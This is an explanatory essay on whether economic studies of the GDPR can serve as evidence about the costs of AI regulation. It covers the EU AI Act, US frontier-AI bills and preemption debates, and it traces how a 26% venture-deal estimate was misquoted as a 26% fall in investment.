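# What Evidence from the GDPR and Other Digital Rules Can Say about AI Safety and Competitiveness

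## The GDPR, AI rules and how one becomes evidence about the other

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main data protection law. Since May 2018 it has applied to nearly every organisation that handles personal data of people in the EU, and economists have since tried to measure its effects on firms, investors and consumers. Their work is now used in the debate over how tightly legislators in Brussels, Washington and the American states should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Opponents of new rules often cite the GDPR as a warning. They argue that the GDPR reduced some measure of innovation, and that AI rules, being regulation too, will reduce competitiveness (the ability of a region's firms to compete with rivals from elsewhere).

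Written out in full, the inference has four steps:

1. The estimate is right. The GDPR really did cause the fall that a study attributes to it.
2. The measure matters. Whatever fell, such as the number of new apps or investment deals, is something people have reason to care about, or moves closely with something they care about.
3. The setting is similar. AI rules would put comparable costs on comparable firms.
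4. The benefits forgone are smaller than the costs. A country that rejects the rule gives up the protection it offers, and that protection is worth less than the lost innovation.

The first three steps support only the conclusion that AI rules will be costly. Concluding that a country shouldn't adopt them also requires the fourth step, which is easy to overlook. The whole argument is also less likely to hold than any one step. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, and treats the steps as independent, should give all four together only about 41%. But if a step fails, that doesn't show that AI rules are cheap. If the GDPR studies turn out to be poor, the cost of AI rules is unknown.

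### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies widely partly because it defines "personal data" and "processing" broadly. Personal data means any information relating to a person, including names, addresses and the identifiers in browser cookies. Processing means almost anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing and sharing it. The law covers businesses, governments and charities, as well as foreign firms that target people in the EU. The economist Garrett Johnson (2023) gives the example of a Canadian online shop that offers delivery to European customers in *Economic research on privacy regulation*.

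An organisation may process personal data only if it has a lawful basis, and the GDPR lists six: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public-interest task, and the organisation's own legitimate interests. A shop that posts a parcel can rely on the contract to use the buyer's address. Legitimate interests are the most flexible basis, but the firm has to weigh its interest against the person's privacy and document the result. Consent gets most of the public attention because of cookie banners. It requires an affirmative act, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) points out that these requirements are so strict that firms cannot use consent at all in many contexts.

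People also gain rights over data that others hold about them. They can ask to see it, have it corrected or deleted, or have it moved to another firm, and they can object to some processing and to decisions that a machine makes alone. Organisations must collect no more data than they need, keep records of what they process, assess risky uses in advance and notify the regulator of a data breach within 72 hours.

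National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and half that for lesser infringements. Typical fines are far smaller. Johnson cites a public tracker that by September 2022 listed 1,279 fines totaling €2 billion, most of them €10,000 or less. The seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

Much of the GDPR's content was old. Hoofnagle and colleagues describe it as an extension of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which few companies obeyed because the penalties were so small. As late as 2017, the French regulator fined Facebook the maximum of €150,000 for tracking users. So a study of Europe before and after May 2018 compares a weakly enforced privacy law with a stricter one that carried serious fines.

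### What AI rules require

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can serve many tasks. It becomes part of a system when someone adds an interface and puts it to use, for instance as a recruitment tool.

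For AI systems, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and requires transparency from systems such as chatbots. Most AI systems face no requirements. The European Commission repeats an estimate from the drafting stage that put the share at 85%. The heavy obligations apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, or because it is used in one of eight sensitive areas. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV sorting as examples of high-risk uses.

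The company that sells the CV-sorting tool (the "provider") must run a risk management process, control the quality of its data, build in logging and human oversight, and supply instructions. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer that uses the tool (the "deployer") must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. Under the high-risk rules, as under the GDPR, a firm that has never trained a model can therefore need a compliance programme.

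The other half of the Act applies to far fewer companies. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four further duties for developers of systemic-risk models: testing the model, mitigating the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against attack. These four duties are frontier rules, meaning rules that bind only the developers of the most capable AI models.

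American states have passed stand-alone rules for frontier AI, rather than including them in a general law on AI systems. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, release a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published risk plans and incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026).

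### Why people reach for the GDPR

Nobody can yet directly measure what the high-risk AI rules cost, because they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they cover a small number of developers over a short period, which leaves little data for statistical analysis.

The GDPR has three advantages for researchers that the AI rules lack. It is broad enough that Johnson calls it a "law of the whole economy", so researchers can look for its effects in almost any industry. It started to apply across the EU on a single known day. Researchers also have eight years of data since then, along with a large literature that has had time to attract criticism. Most of the figures on how a big European technology law affected business are about the GDPR.

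Measuring a law's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. This is difficult when the law covers a whole continent at once, plus the foreign firms that sell there, because few unaffected firms remain for comparison.

### How economists estimate the effect

Counting European investment deals before and after May 2018 isn't enough, because plenty of other things changed at the same time. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, a method that estimates a rule's effect by comparing the change in a regulated group with the change in an unregulated one. Here are some invented numbers for deals in young technology firms:

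| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (regulated) | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| US (unregulated) | 100 | 110 | +10 |

If European deals would otherwise have grown as American ones did, they would have reached 110. The estimated effect is (95 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −15 deals, or about 14% of the 110. European deals actually fell by only 5. The other 10 are the growth seen in America, which the method assumes Europe missed because of the law.

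The method assumes that without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, and it is reassuring if they did, but no one can observe a Europe without the GDPR. Suppose a slump unrelated to privacy law caused 5 of Europe's 15 lost deals that year. The method would still attribute all 15 to the GDPR instead of 10. Johnson warns that a large EU-specific shock after May 2018 would bias many of the studies in this way.

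The comparison group must also be unaffected by the rule, which is doubtful for the GDPR. If investors moved 4 of America's 10 extra deals there from Europe to avoid the new law, America would have had 106 deals without the GDPR. Under the parallel trends assumption, Europe would have had 106 too, so the true effect is 95 − 106 = −11 and the study overstates the damage. But the study could also understate it. If the GDPR discouraged investors from backing American firms with European customers, and America lost 4 deals as a result, the right benchmark is 114 and the true effect is −19. Both are plausible, since capital crosses the Atlantic easily and the GDPR applies to American firms that serve Europeans.

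Even the GDPR's start date is ambiguous, because the EU adopted the law in April 2016, two years before it applied. A firm that prepared in 2017 had already changed during the "before" period, while one that put off compliance until 2019 would show little change in the first year "after".

Researchers have found ways around some of these problems. One is to compare websites with the same websites a year earlier, which removes the need for a foreign comparison group but assumes the two years would have followed the same path without the GDPR. Another is to compare European firms that depend heavily on data with European firms that don't. This accounts for the slump if it hit both groups equally, but it misses any cost of the GDPR that both groups paid, because that cost cancels out.

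### From an estimate to a judgement about AI rules

Even if a study overcomes all of these problems, it has measured only one law in one place. Its external validity, the extent to which its findings hold in other settings, is still uncertain. Johnson stresses that firms' compliance with the GDPR and regulators' enforcement of it both varied a great deal, including by country and industry. An estimate therefore reflects the GDPR as firms followed it and regulators enforced it. Using that estimate to predict the effects of the same text under strict enforcement is already an extrapolation, and using it to predict the effects of a law on exam-scoring software is a bigger one.

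How well evidence about a GDPR cost applies to AI rules depends partly on how the cost varies with firm size. Fixed compliance costs, meaning costs of obeying a rule that do not grow in proportion to a firm's size, weigh more on small firms. If legal advice and documentation cost €200,000, that is 10% of turnover for a firm with sales of €2 million and 0.01% for one with sales of €2 billion. Other costs grow with the firm, such as answering customers' requests to see their data, which takes more work when there are more customers.

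EU legislators take this difference into account. *A view from Brussels*, from the IAPP, the main association of privacy professionals, reports that a new law extends the GDPR's record-keeping exemption for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones, with fewer than 1,000 employees, unless their processing is risky. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxes the AI Act's duty to train staff in AI, partly because of the burden on smaller enterprises. A rule that binds only very large developers could involve the same €200,000 but affect the market quite differently.

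Ideally, the studies would measure welfare, which is the total benefit to people minus the total cost, including benefits and harms that have no market price. Nobody can observe welfare directly, so researchers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it, such as the number of new apps. This proxy is reasonable if the apps that disappear are like the apps that remain. But if the apps that disappear are mostly ones that nobody opened, or that made their money by selling users' locations, the number can fall a long way while welfare hardly changes or even rises.

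A drop in activity in the European market doesn't by itself show that European firms became less competitive with American ones, because the GDPR also binds foreign firms when they serve Europeans. European firms may still have lost ground, since a European start-up usually has more of its customers in Europe, but showing this takes separate evidence.

The value of preventing a disaster is the hardest thing to estimate from data like these. Frontier rules are mostly about tail risks, which are small probabilities of very large losses. The California law, in the copy from AGORA, defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a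 rule that halved that chance would be worth $500 million a year in expected losses avoided. But even without the rule, the chance of eight years passing with no disaster would be more than 99%. An economist with eight years of data, as the GDPR now offers, would almost certainly find the rule's costs and no sign of its benefit.

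## The American case: Europe as a warning against AI regulation

American opponents of AI regulation often begin with the history of the internet. In the 1990s Congress left internet companies mostly alone, while Europe restricted how they could use data. The US now has most of the world's largest technology companies and nearly all of the leading Western AI developers. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress want to repeat the American approach with AI. They have directed much of the argument at US states, because California, New York and others have passed AI laws while Congress has passed no general one.

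### The argument at its strongest

A start-up with ten employees has no legal department. If a law requires it to assess a product's risks before launch, a founder must write the assessment or the firm must hire a lawyer, and either way the product ships later. If the law is vague, the firm also pays to find out whether the law covers it. All of this happens before the firm has much revenue. Some founders will expect these expenses and build something else, and legislators will never hear from the companies they didn't start. This is a good reason to take statistical studies of earlier rules seriously, since they are one of the few ways to detect such missing firms.

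Large firms can afford to comply with regulation, and they may even profit from it. If complying costs a large developer $10 million a year, but the same rule keeps out a rival that would have taken $30 million of its annual profit, the developer ends up $20 million a year better off. Vice President JD Vance raised this worry in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting in Paris. He said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. That's a fair question, though a rule can benefit both. A company may also support a rule because it already does what the rule requires.

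The next complaint is that fifty state AI laws would reduce the advantage American firms have long had from a big home market with one set of rules. European firms sell across 27 countries with their own regulators and languages. By May 2025 the number of AI bills had reached about 1,000, a figure that the law scholar Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street, put in the title of an article calling for preemption (when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject). Most bills fail, but a start-up can't know in advance which ones will pass.

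A separate complaint from the one about a patchwork of state laws is that a single state can set national policy. Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* lists other articles with titles such as *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*. The concern is that developers won't build a separate model for California, so its law will in effect apply nationwide, including to people who can't vote there. But if one state does set the rule for the whole country, firms face one rule instead of fifty. A patchwork raises compliance costs only to the extent that state laws differ in ways a firm can't satisfy with a single policy. California's and New York's frontier laws overlap heavily, so a developer can reuse much of its compliance work. Federal preemption would address both complaints, but they can't both fully apply to the same law.

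The last argument is about competition with China. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards," and adds that the leader will also gain economically and militarily. The reasoning is that more users bring more revenue, which pays for more computing power and better models, which attract more users. If so, a country that falls behind can't recover just by repealing the law that slowed it down.

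The American lead in AI is large in private investment but smaller in model performance. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) puts private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the US and $9 billion in China, although it also estimates Chinese public spending at $56 billion in 2025. It quotes a Microsoft report from November 2025 that found seven countries with a model among the top 200, the last of them only 11 months behind the US. A lead of a few months could disappear before Congress could amend a statute. But the argument against regulation needs an estimate of how long a particular rule would delay a leading developer. A rule that requires two weeks of documentation would affect the race very differently from one that requires six months of testing, and neither the Action Plan nor the Council's passage on deregulation gives a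 figure for either kind of delay.

### What the AI Action Plan cites

The White House published the Action Plan in July 2025 as its main statement of AI policy. The plan's introduction criticizes "onerous regulation" and quotes Vance's warning, in his Paris speech, that restricting AI would benefit incumbents and mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations."

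Vance did talk about the GDPR in Paris, in a part of the speech that the Plan leaves out. He said that small firms either pay endless legal compliance costs or risk massive fines, and that some have found it easier to block European users altogether. He cited no study for this. The *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* did block European readers when the GDPR took effect. But both papers belonged to a large publisher, so they are poor examples of what happens to small firms, and two cases don't show how common the practice was.

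The speech that the Plan cites gives no evidence. The rest of the Plan offers none from Europe either, and never mentions the EU, the GDPR or the AI Act. It comes closest in a passage on international bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD and the G7, where the White House complains that too many of their efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct. Nearly all of the Plan's 30 footnotes cite statutes, executive orders and other government documents, and none cites an economic study of regulation.

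Anyone who cites the Plan as evidence about Europe is citing one politician's opinion. Governments rarely footnote strategy documents as thoroughly as journal articles, and the administration may well have had studies in mind that it didn't cite.

The Plan is also less hostile to rules than its rhetoric suggests. The White House wants to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, but it also says Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation." The Plan attributes slow AI adoption in hospitals and other large organisations to both a complex regulatory landscape and a lack of clear governance and risk standards. If the lack of standards does slow adoption, some standards would speed it up.

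The White House goes further on catastrophic risks. The Plan tells the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also calls for a binding rule outside the AI industry, which would require every institution that receives federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. The government would enforce this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation." The White House opposes onerous regulation but evidently considers some compulsory safety rules worthwhile.

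### What the Council of Economic Advisers cites

Unlike the Plan, the report by the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's team of economists, compares the US with Europe directly. The Council reports that the EU's share of world GDP fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, and that private AI investment between 2013 and 2024 totaled more than $470 billion in the US and roughly $50 billion in the EU.

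Those large gaps are weak evidence about the GDPR's effects. Europe's share fell over 45 years, and 38 of them had passed before the GDPR applied. The Council attributes part of the fall to fast growth in emerging markets. Citing an International Monetary Fund article, it explains the gap between American and European growth mainly by stronger American productivity growth, especially in technology, and America's better business environment. A business environment includes regulation, but also taxes, bankruptcy law and the supply of venture capital, and the Council doesn't try to separate their effects.

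Later, in two sentences on deregulation, the Council asserts that excessive regulation raises costs and prices, stifles competition and innovation, slows growth, reduces the number of start-ups and increases poverty, with small businesses hit hardest. Eight footnotes cite seven works in support, including an estimate, published by the National Association of Manufacturers, of the total cost of federal regulation, and several academic studies of federal rules in general. None of the seven is about the GDPR or AI.

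The footnote for innovation is the most interesting because it leads to a strong study of French labour law, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023). Many French labour rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council. Using patents to measure innovation, the economists found that the share of innovating firms drops just below this threshold. Firms usually innovate more when demand for their products rises for reasons outside their control, but those just under 50 employees responded much less. This is probably because a successful invention makes a firm grow, and growth brings new obligations for a firm with 48 employees. The economists fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that the rules lower innovation across the French economy by about 5%. The loss was in incremental inventions, with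 little sign of harm to radical ones.

This design avoids the comparison-group problem in the GDPR studies, because firms on either side of the threshold operate in the same country in the same year. But the result is about works councils and similar duties, and much of the damage comes from the threshold itself, which gives firms a reason to stay small. The AI Act's high-risk rules mostly depend on what a system is for, so hiring a fiftieth employee doesn't trigger them. Frontier rules do have thresholds, usually set in training compute or revenue, and a developer just below one could in principle stay there to avoid the rules. But only a few developers are close to these thresholds, and the gain from building a better model is much larger than the cost of publishing a safety plan.

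Legislators who want to spare small firms a fixed compliance cost usually exempt them, but an exemption creates the kind of threshold that Aghion and his colleagues found harmful in France.

The Council estimates that the administration's deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth for two decades, which compounds to between 6% and 17% by 2045. The estimate comes from the Council's June 2025 study of deregulation throughout the economy, and no part of it is specific to AI. Using it as the cost of AI regulation would overstate that cost by including the cost of rules on everything else.

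Even the deregulation that the Council connects with AI is mostly about construction. The Council describes a July 2025 executive order that speeds up permits for data centres and the power plants and factories that serve them. Permits are plausibly a serious obstacle to AI development, but a government can streamline them and still require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The Council also generally excludes artificial general intelligence (AI that could do all the intellectual tasks humans can) from its analysis, though it notes that the leading American developers are trying to build it. The prospect of far more capable systems is one of the main reasons people propose frontier rules, so the report barely addresses the benefits of those rules.

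### Who does cite the GDPR studies

The studies reach Washington mainly through think tanks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which receives some funding from technology companies, has followed them from the start. In 2019 its Center for Data Innovation published Eline Chivot and Daniel Castro's *What the Evidence Shows About the Impact of the GDPR After One Year*, which collected early findings on the law's costs, including an estimate that it had reduced venture investment in European technology firms. Thierer draws on the same literature to argue that the US should not copy Europe.

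Congress heard the case repeatedly in 2025 while considering a moratorium on state AI laws. In September, Thierer testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The immediate target was California, and Europe served as an example of where California might lead.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, compared the American and European economies at a hearing in May 2025. He argued that they were about the same size in the 1990s and that the American one is now about 50% larger, largely because of technology and shale oil and gas. This comparison depends on exchange rates and includes an energy boom unrelated to data protection, and most of the period it covers came before the GDPR. A careful GDPR study is much better evidence about regulation because it tries to remove such influences,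 even though a good comparison group is hard to find.

The GDPR studies are most relevant to the American case's claims about costs to small firms and the advantage to incumbents, because economists can count small firms and measure market shares. They provide little evidence about the effects of a patchwork of laws. The GDPR replaced differing national laws with one text, so if it was costly, a uniform law can be costly too. National authorities still handled enforcement, which left some fragmentation, but the studies mostly measure the combined effect of the law and its enforcement. Studies of European start-ups also can't show how long it would take the US to regain a lead over China.

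ITIF has a more relevant estimate for a patchwork of state laws. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022) projected that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, firms would pay roughly $100 billion a year to comply with laws from outside their home state. The projection scaled up earlier cost estimates, so any errors in them carry over. About 20 states now have such laws, and researchers could compare the projection with what firms have spent. The result would be a better guide to the cost of 50 state AI laws than any evidence from Europe.

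### From a moratorium to federal bills

Congress first considered blocking state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, distinguishes a moratorium, which pauses state authority without requiring a federal standard, from preemption, which replaces state laws with federal ones. It accepts that preemption can be appropriate if it is narrow and comes with strong federal protections. It also points to a third arrangement, used in the Clean Air Act, in which federal standards set a minimum and states may go further.

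On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* describes as the latest attempt at preemption after the failures in Congress. A president can't simply cancel a state law, so the order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Trump's stated reasons, which don't mention Europe, include the patchwork of state laws, its burden on start-ups and the race with foreign adversaries.

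In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats, labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

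Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. It would displace state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal framework covers, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Lori Trahan's office, that change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft.

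Some of the bill's supporters share the administration's dislike of heavy regulation. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Lori Trahan's office quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Hammond praises the bill for concentrating oversight on the handful of companies at the frontier and wants government to "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone." He takes the small-firm argument seriously and still supports a safety law.

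The remaining objections are mostly about what states would lose and when. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Another supporter in the same release from Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Otherwise there could be a period without working rules.

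In September a group of senators began negotiating something stronger. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that the negotiators wanted to make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the plan included a duty of care, which would legally require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would cover only the most advanced models and would override state AI laws. Cruz was one of the three lead negotiators, with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They hadn't published a text and were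 still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten-year pause on most of them | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and pressure through funding | None |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits twice a year |
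| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Override limited to catastrophic risks | Safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reports |
| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Override | Duty of care, possible block on release |

Preemption determines which government writes the rules, and frontier duties are what the most advanced developers must do. The table shows that Congress can adopt preemption with or without frontier duties. It could also adopt frontier duties without preemption by setting a federal minimum, on the model of the Clean Air Act. Even if Thierer and others are right about everything they say about the patchwork, their argument supports having one national law but does not by itself justify a weak one. Whether the law should be weak depends on the cost of its duties and the harm they prevent, and evidence about the GDPR would have to help answer that question.

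The two goals are harder to separate in politics, because a legislator who mainly wants to preempt state laws may vote for audits to do so, and one who mainly wants audits may accept preemption in exchange. Cruz's part in the Senate talks therefore doesn't show that he has changed his mind about the cost of regulation.

The talks had stalled by 29 September, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The top Democrat on the Commerce Committee then released a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). In November the Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change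 but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the proposals in the table. Unless the FRONTIER Act becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again to revive it.

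## The European case: simplify and delay the AI Act

While Congress argued over a first federal AI law, the EU amended the one it already had. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and legislators adopted in June 2026, delays the AI Act's high-risk rules and loosens several smaller duties. ("Omnibus" is Brussels jargon for a law that amends existing laws in bulk.)

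Supporters of the change made two arguments, often in the same speech. The growth argument is that digital rules, above all the GDPR, have held back European technology firms, and that the AI Act will do the same. The readiness argument is that the technical standards, guidance and national authorities that firms needed to comply were late, so firms couldn't meet the August 2026 deadline.

Studies of the GDPR are relevant to the growth argument. Checking the readiness argument mostly requires comparing the dates when the standards become available with the dates when the rules take effect. The readiness argument alone supports waiting for the standards and then applying the rules in full, whereas the growth argument supports lighter rules even if every standard had arrived on time.

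### The growth argument

Its best-known advocate is Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, who wrote a report on European competitiveness for the Commission in 2024. Draghi blamed Europe's lag on many things besides regulation, including, according to the think tank ICLE, high energy costs, fragmented capital markets and poor conditions for venture capital. He also counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that limits on storing and processing data make it harder to assemble large datasets for training AI.

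In February 2025, Draghi told the European Parliament that the GDPR had made data an estimated 20% more expensive for companies in the EU. That September, at a conference marking his report's first anniversary, he presented the estimate as fact. "Research backs this up," he said, according to the European Commission's transcript, and the GDPR "has raised" the cost of data by about 20% compared with American firms.

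He didn't name the research in the speech, but the figure matches a 2024 working paper by the economist Mert Demirer and three co-authors. They inferred the 20% from a model of how firms use data storage and computing, rather than observing a price rise directly. In the text published in Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), Draghi used the figure to support a point about legal uncertainty over the use of public web data to train AI models. An estimate of what ordinary firms' data cost them in the two years after May 2018 is little evidence about the effects of that uncertainty.

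Markeviciute (2025), in *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*, quotes Draghi as saying that the AI Act's first bans had "landed without major complications" and that codes of practice had "clarified responsibilities" for model developers. In his 2024 report he had complained about the extra duties on models above a computing threshold, but in the speech he asked for a pause only for the high-risk rules, "until we better understand the drawbacks."

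The trouble with this request is that a rule has few measurable drawbacks until it applies, so a pause alone won't reveal them. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, might reveal some, but the EU has also postponed the deadline for national sandboxes, to August 2027.

Companies wanted more than Draghi did. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" (Kroet and Genovese, 2025). They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Their letter made a readiness argument, that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and a growth argument, that a pause would show investors that Europe was serious about competitiveness. They cited no economic study for either argument.

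Think tanks did cite the GDPR studies. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market institutes, lists fewer app launches, less web tracking and fewer venture capital deals as effects of the GDPR, and predicts that the AI Act will bring even more complexity. Less web tracking is an odd thing to count as a harm, since legislators hoped the privacy law would reduce unwanted tracking.

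The most prominent academic version of this case is *The Constitution of Innovation* (Garicano, Holmström and Petit, 2025), published nine days before the Commission's proposal. Luis Garicano is an economist and former member of the European Parliament, Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, and Nicolas Petit is a professor of competition law. They argue that the EU should return to its original job of building a common market. They write that the GDPR favours American technology giants, which can afford to comply, and that it reduced European technology venture investment by 26% relative to the US. They add that the AI Act "follows the same logic" by imposing technical requirements before Europe has created a single major AI company.

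That sentence is their whole case against the AI Act, and they offer no evidence about the Act itself. Most of the manifesto is about other things, such as commercial courts, company law and expiry dates for legislation. The law professor Alessandro Mantelero (2025), in *About 'The Constitution of Innovation'*, calls the manifesto "largely anecdotal". That is unfair as a description of the sentence on venture capital, which is based on a peer-reviewed study, though it doesn't report the study's findings quite accurately.

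Even if every GDPR estimate is right, regulation is only one possible explanation for Europe's lag. Meyers (2025), in *European Economic Growth in the Age of AI*, reports that between 1995 and 2005, long before the GDPR, productivity in services grew by 3.2% a year in the US and 0.9% in Europe. He also reports that European companies outside finance get 89% of their financing from loans, compared with 25% in the US. Banks want collateral and steady repayments, which a start-up with an untested AI product can't offer.

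*America and Europe have taken different routes on trying to 'control AI'* (Cassidy, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports on an Amazon Web Services survey that asked European start-ups why they would leave. They cited more available funding (56%), faster international growth (50%), access to global markets (46%) and lower operating costs (45%). The founders' main concern was money, though regulation could be part of their operating costs.

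### How 26% of deals became 26% of investment

The venture capital figure comes from *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2021 paper by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. They found that after the GDPR took effect, the number of venture deals per month in the EU fell by 26.1% compared with the US and by 34.2% compared with the rest of the world. Garicano described their results accurately in an earlier post for the newsletter Silicon Continent.

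The manifesto calls the number of deals "technology venture investment", which most readers will take to mean money. The think tank ITIF then repeated the figure on a web page about the transatlantic funding gap. The page cites the manifesto and doesn't mention the study.

| Where the figure appears | What fell | When | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021 | Number of monthly deals, by 26.1% relative to the US | Short run after May 2018 | Their own analysis |
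| Silicon Continent | Number of monthly deals, by 26.1% relative to the US | After the GDPR's rollout | The study |
| Garicano and colleagues | "Technology venture investment", by 26% relative to the US | Not stated | The study, in an endnote |
| ITIF | Venture capital investment, by 26% relative to the US | Since the GDPR | The manifesto |

The change from the number of deals to the amount of money matters because deals vary so much in size. Suppose 100 deals raise €1 billion in total, and 26 of them are for new firms raising €1 million each. If those 26 deals disappear, the number of deals falls by 26% but the money falls by only 2.6%. If the 26 largest deals disappear instead, the money falls by well over 26%. The study therefore has to estimate the effect on money separately.

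ITIF's claim that investment "has fallen" since the GDPR also leaves out the time period. Jia, Jin and Wagman put "short-run" in their title because they studied the period soon after May 2018, but ITIF's wording covers all the years since. It also presents an estimated effect as an observed trend, but the estimate could be −26% even if European deals had risen.

After the 26% figure, ITIF cites a cumulative gap of $1.21 trillion between American and European venture investment from 2015 to 2024. The GDPR did not apply for the first three years of that period. The US also started with a much larger venture capital industry, so most of the gap would probably exist under any privacy law.

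Anyone who searches for the 26% figure may also come across a separate study by Demirer and his co-authors, which found that European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones two years after the GDPR. The two studies measured different outcomes, and the matching figures are a coincidence.

None of this shows that the original estimate is wrong. Nicholas Martin and Max von Grafenstein reviewed the research on the GDPR and innovation and concluded that the law has probably hurt innovation on balance, though they found significant flaws in some widely discussed papers and acknowledged some positive effects in Europe. But a legislator who learned about the 26% figure from ITIF would be badly misinformed about what the economists measured.

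### The readiness argument

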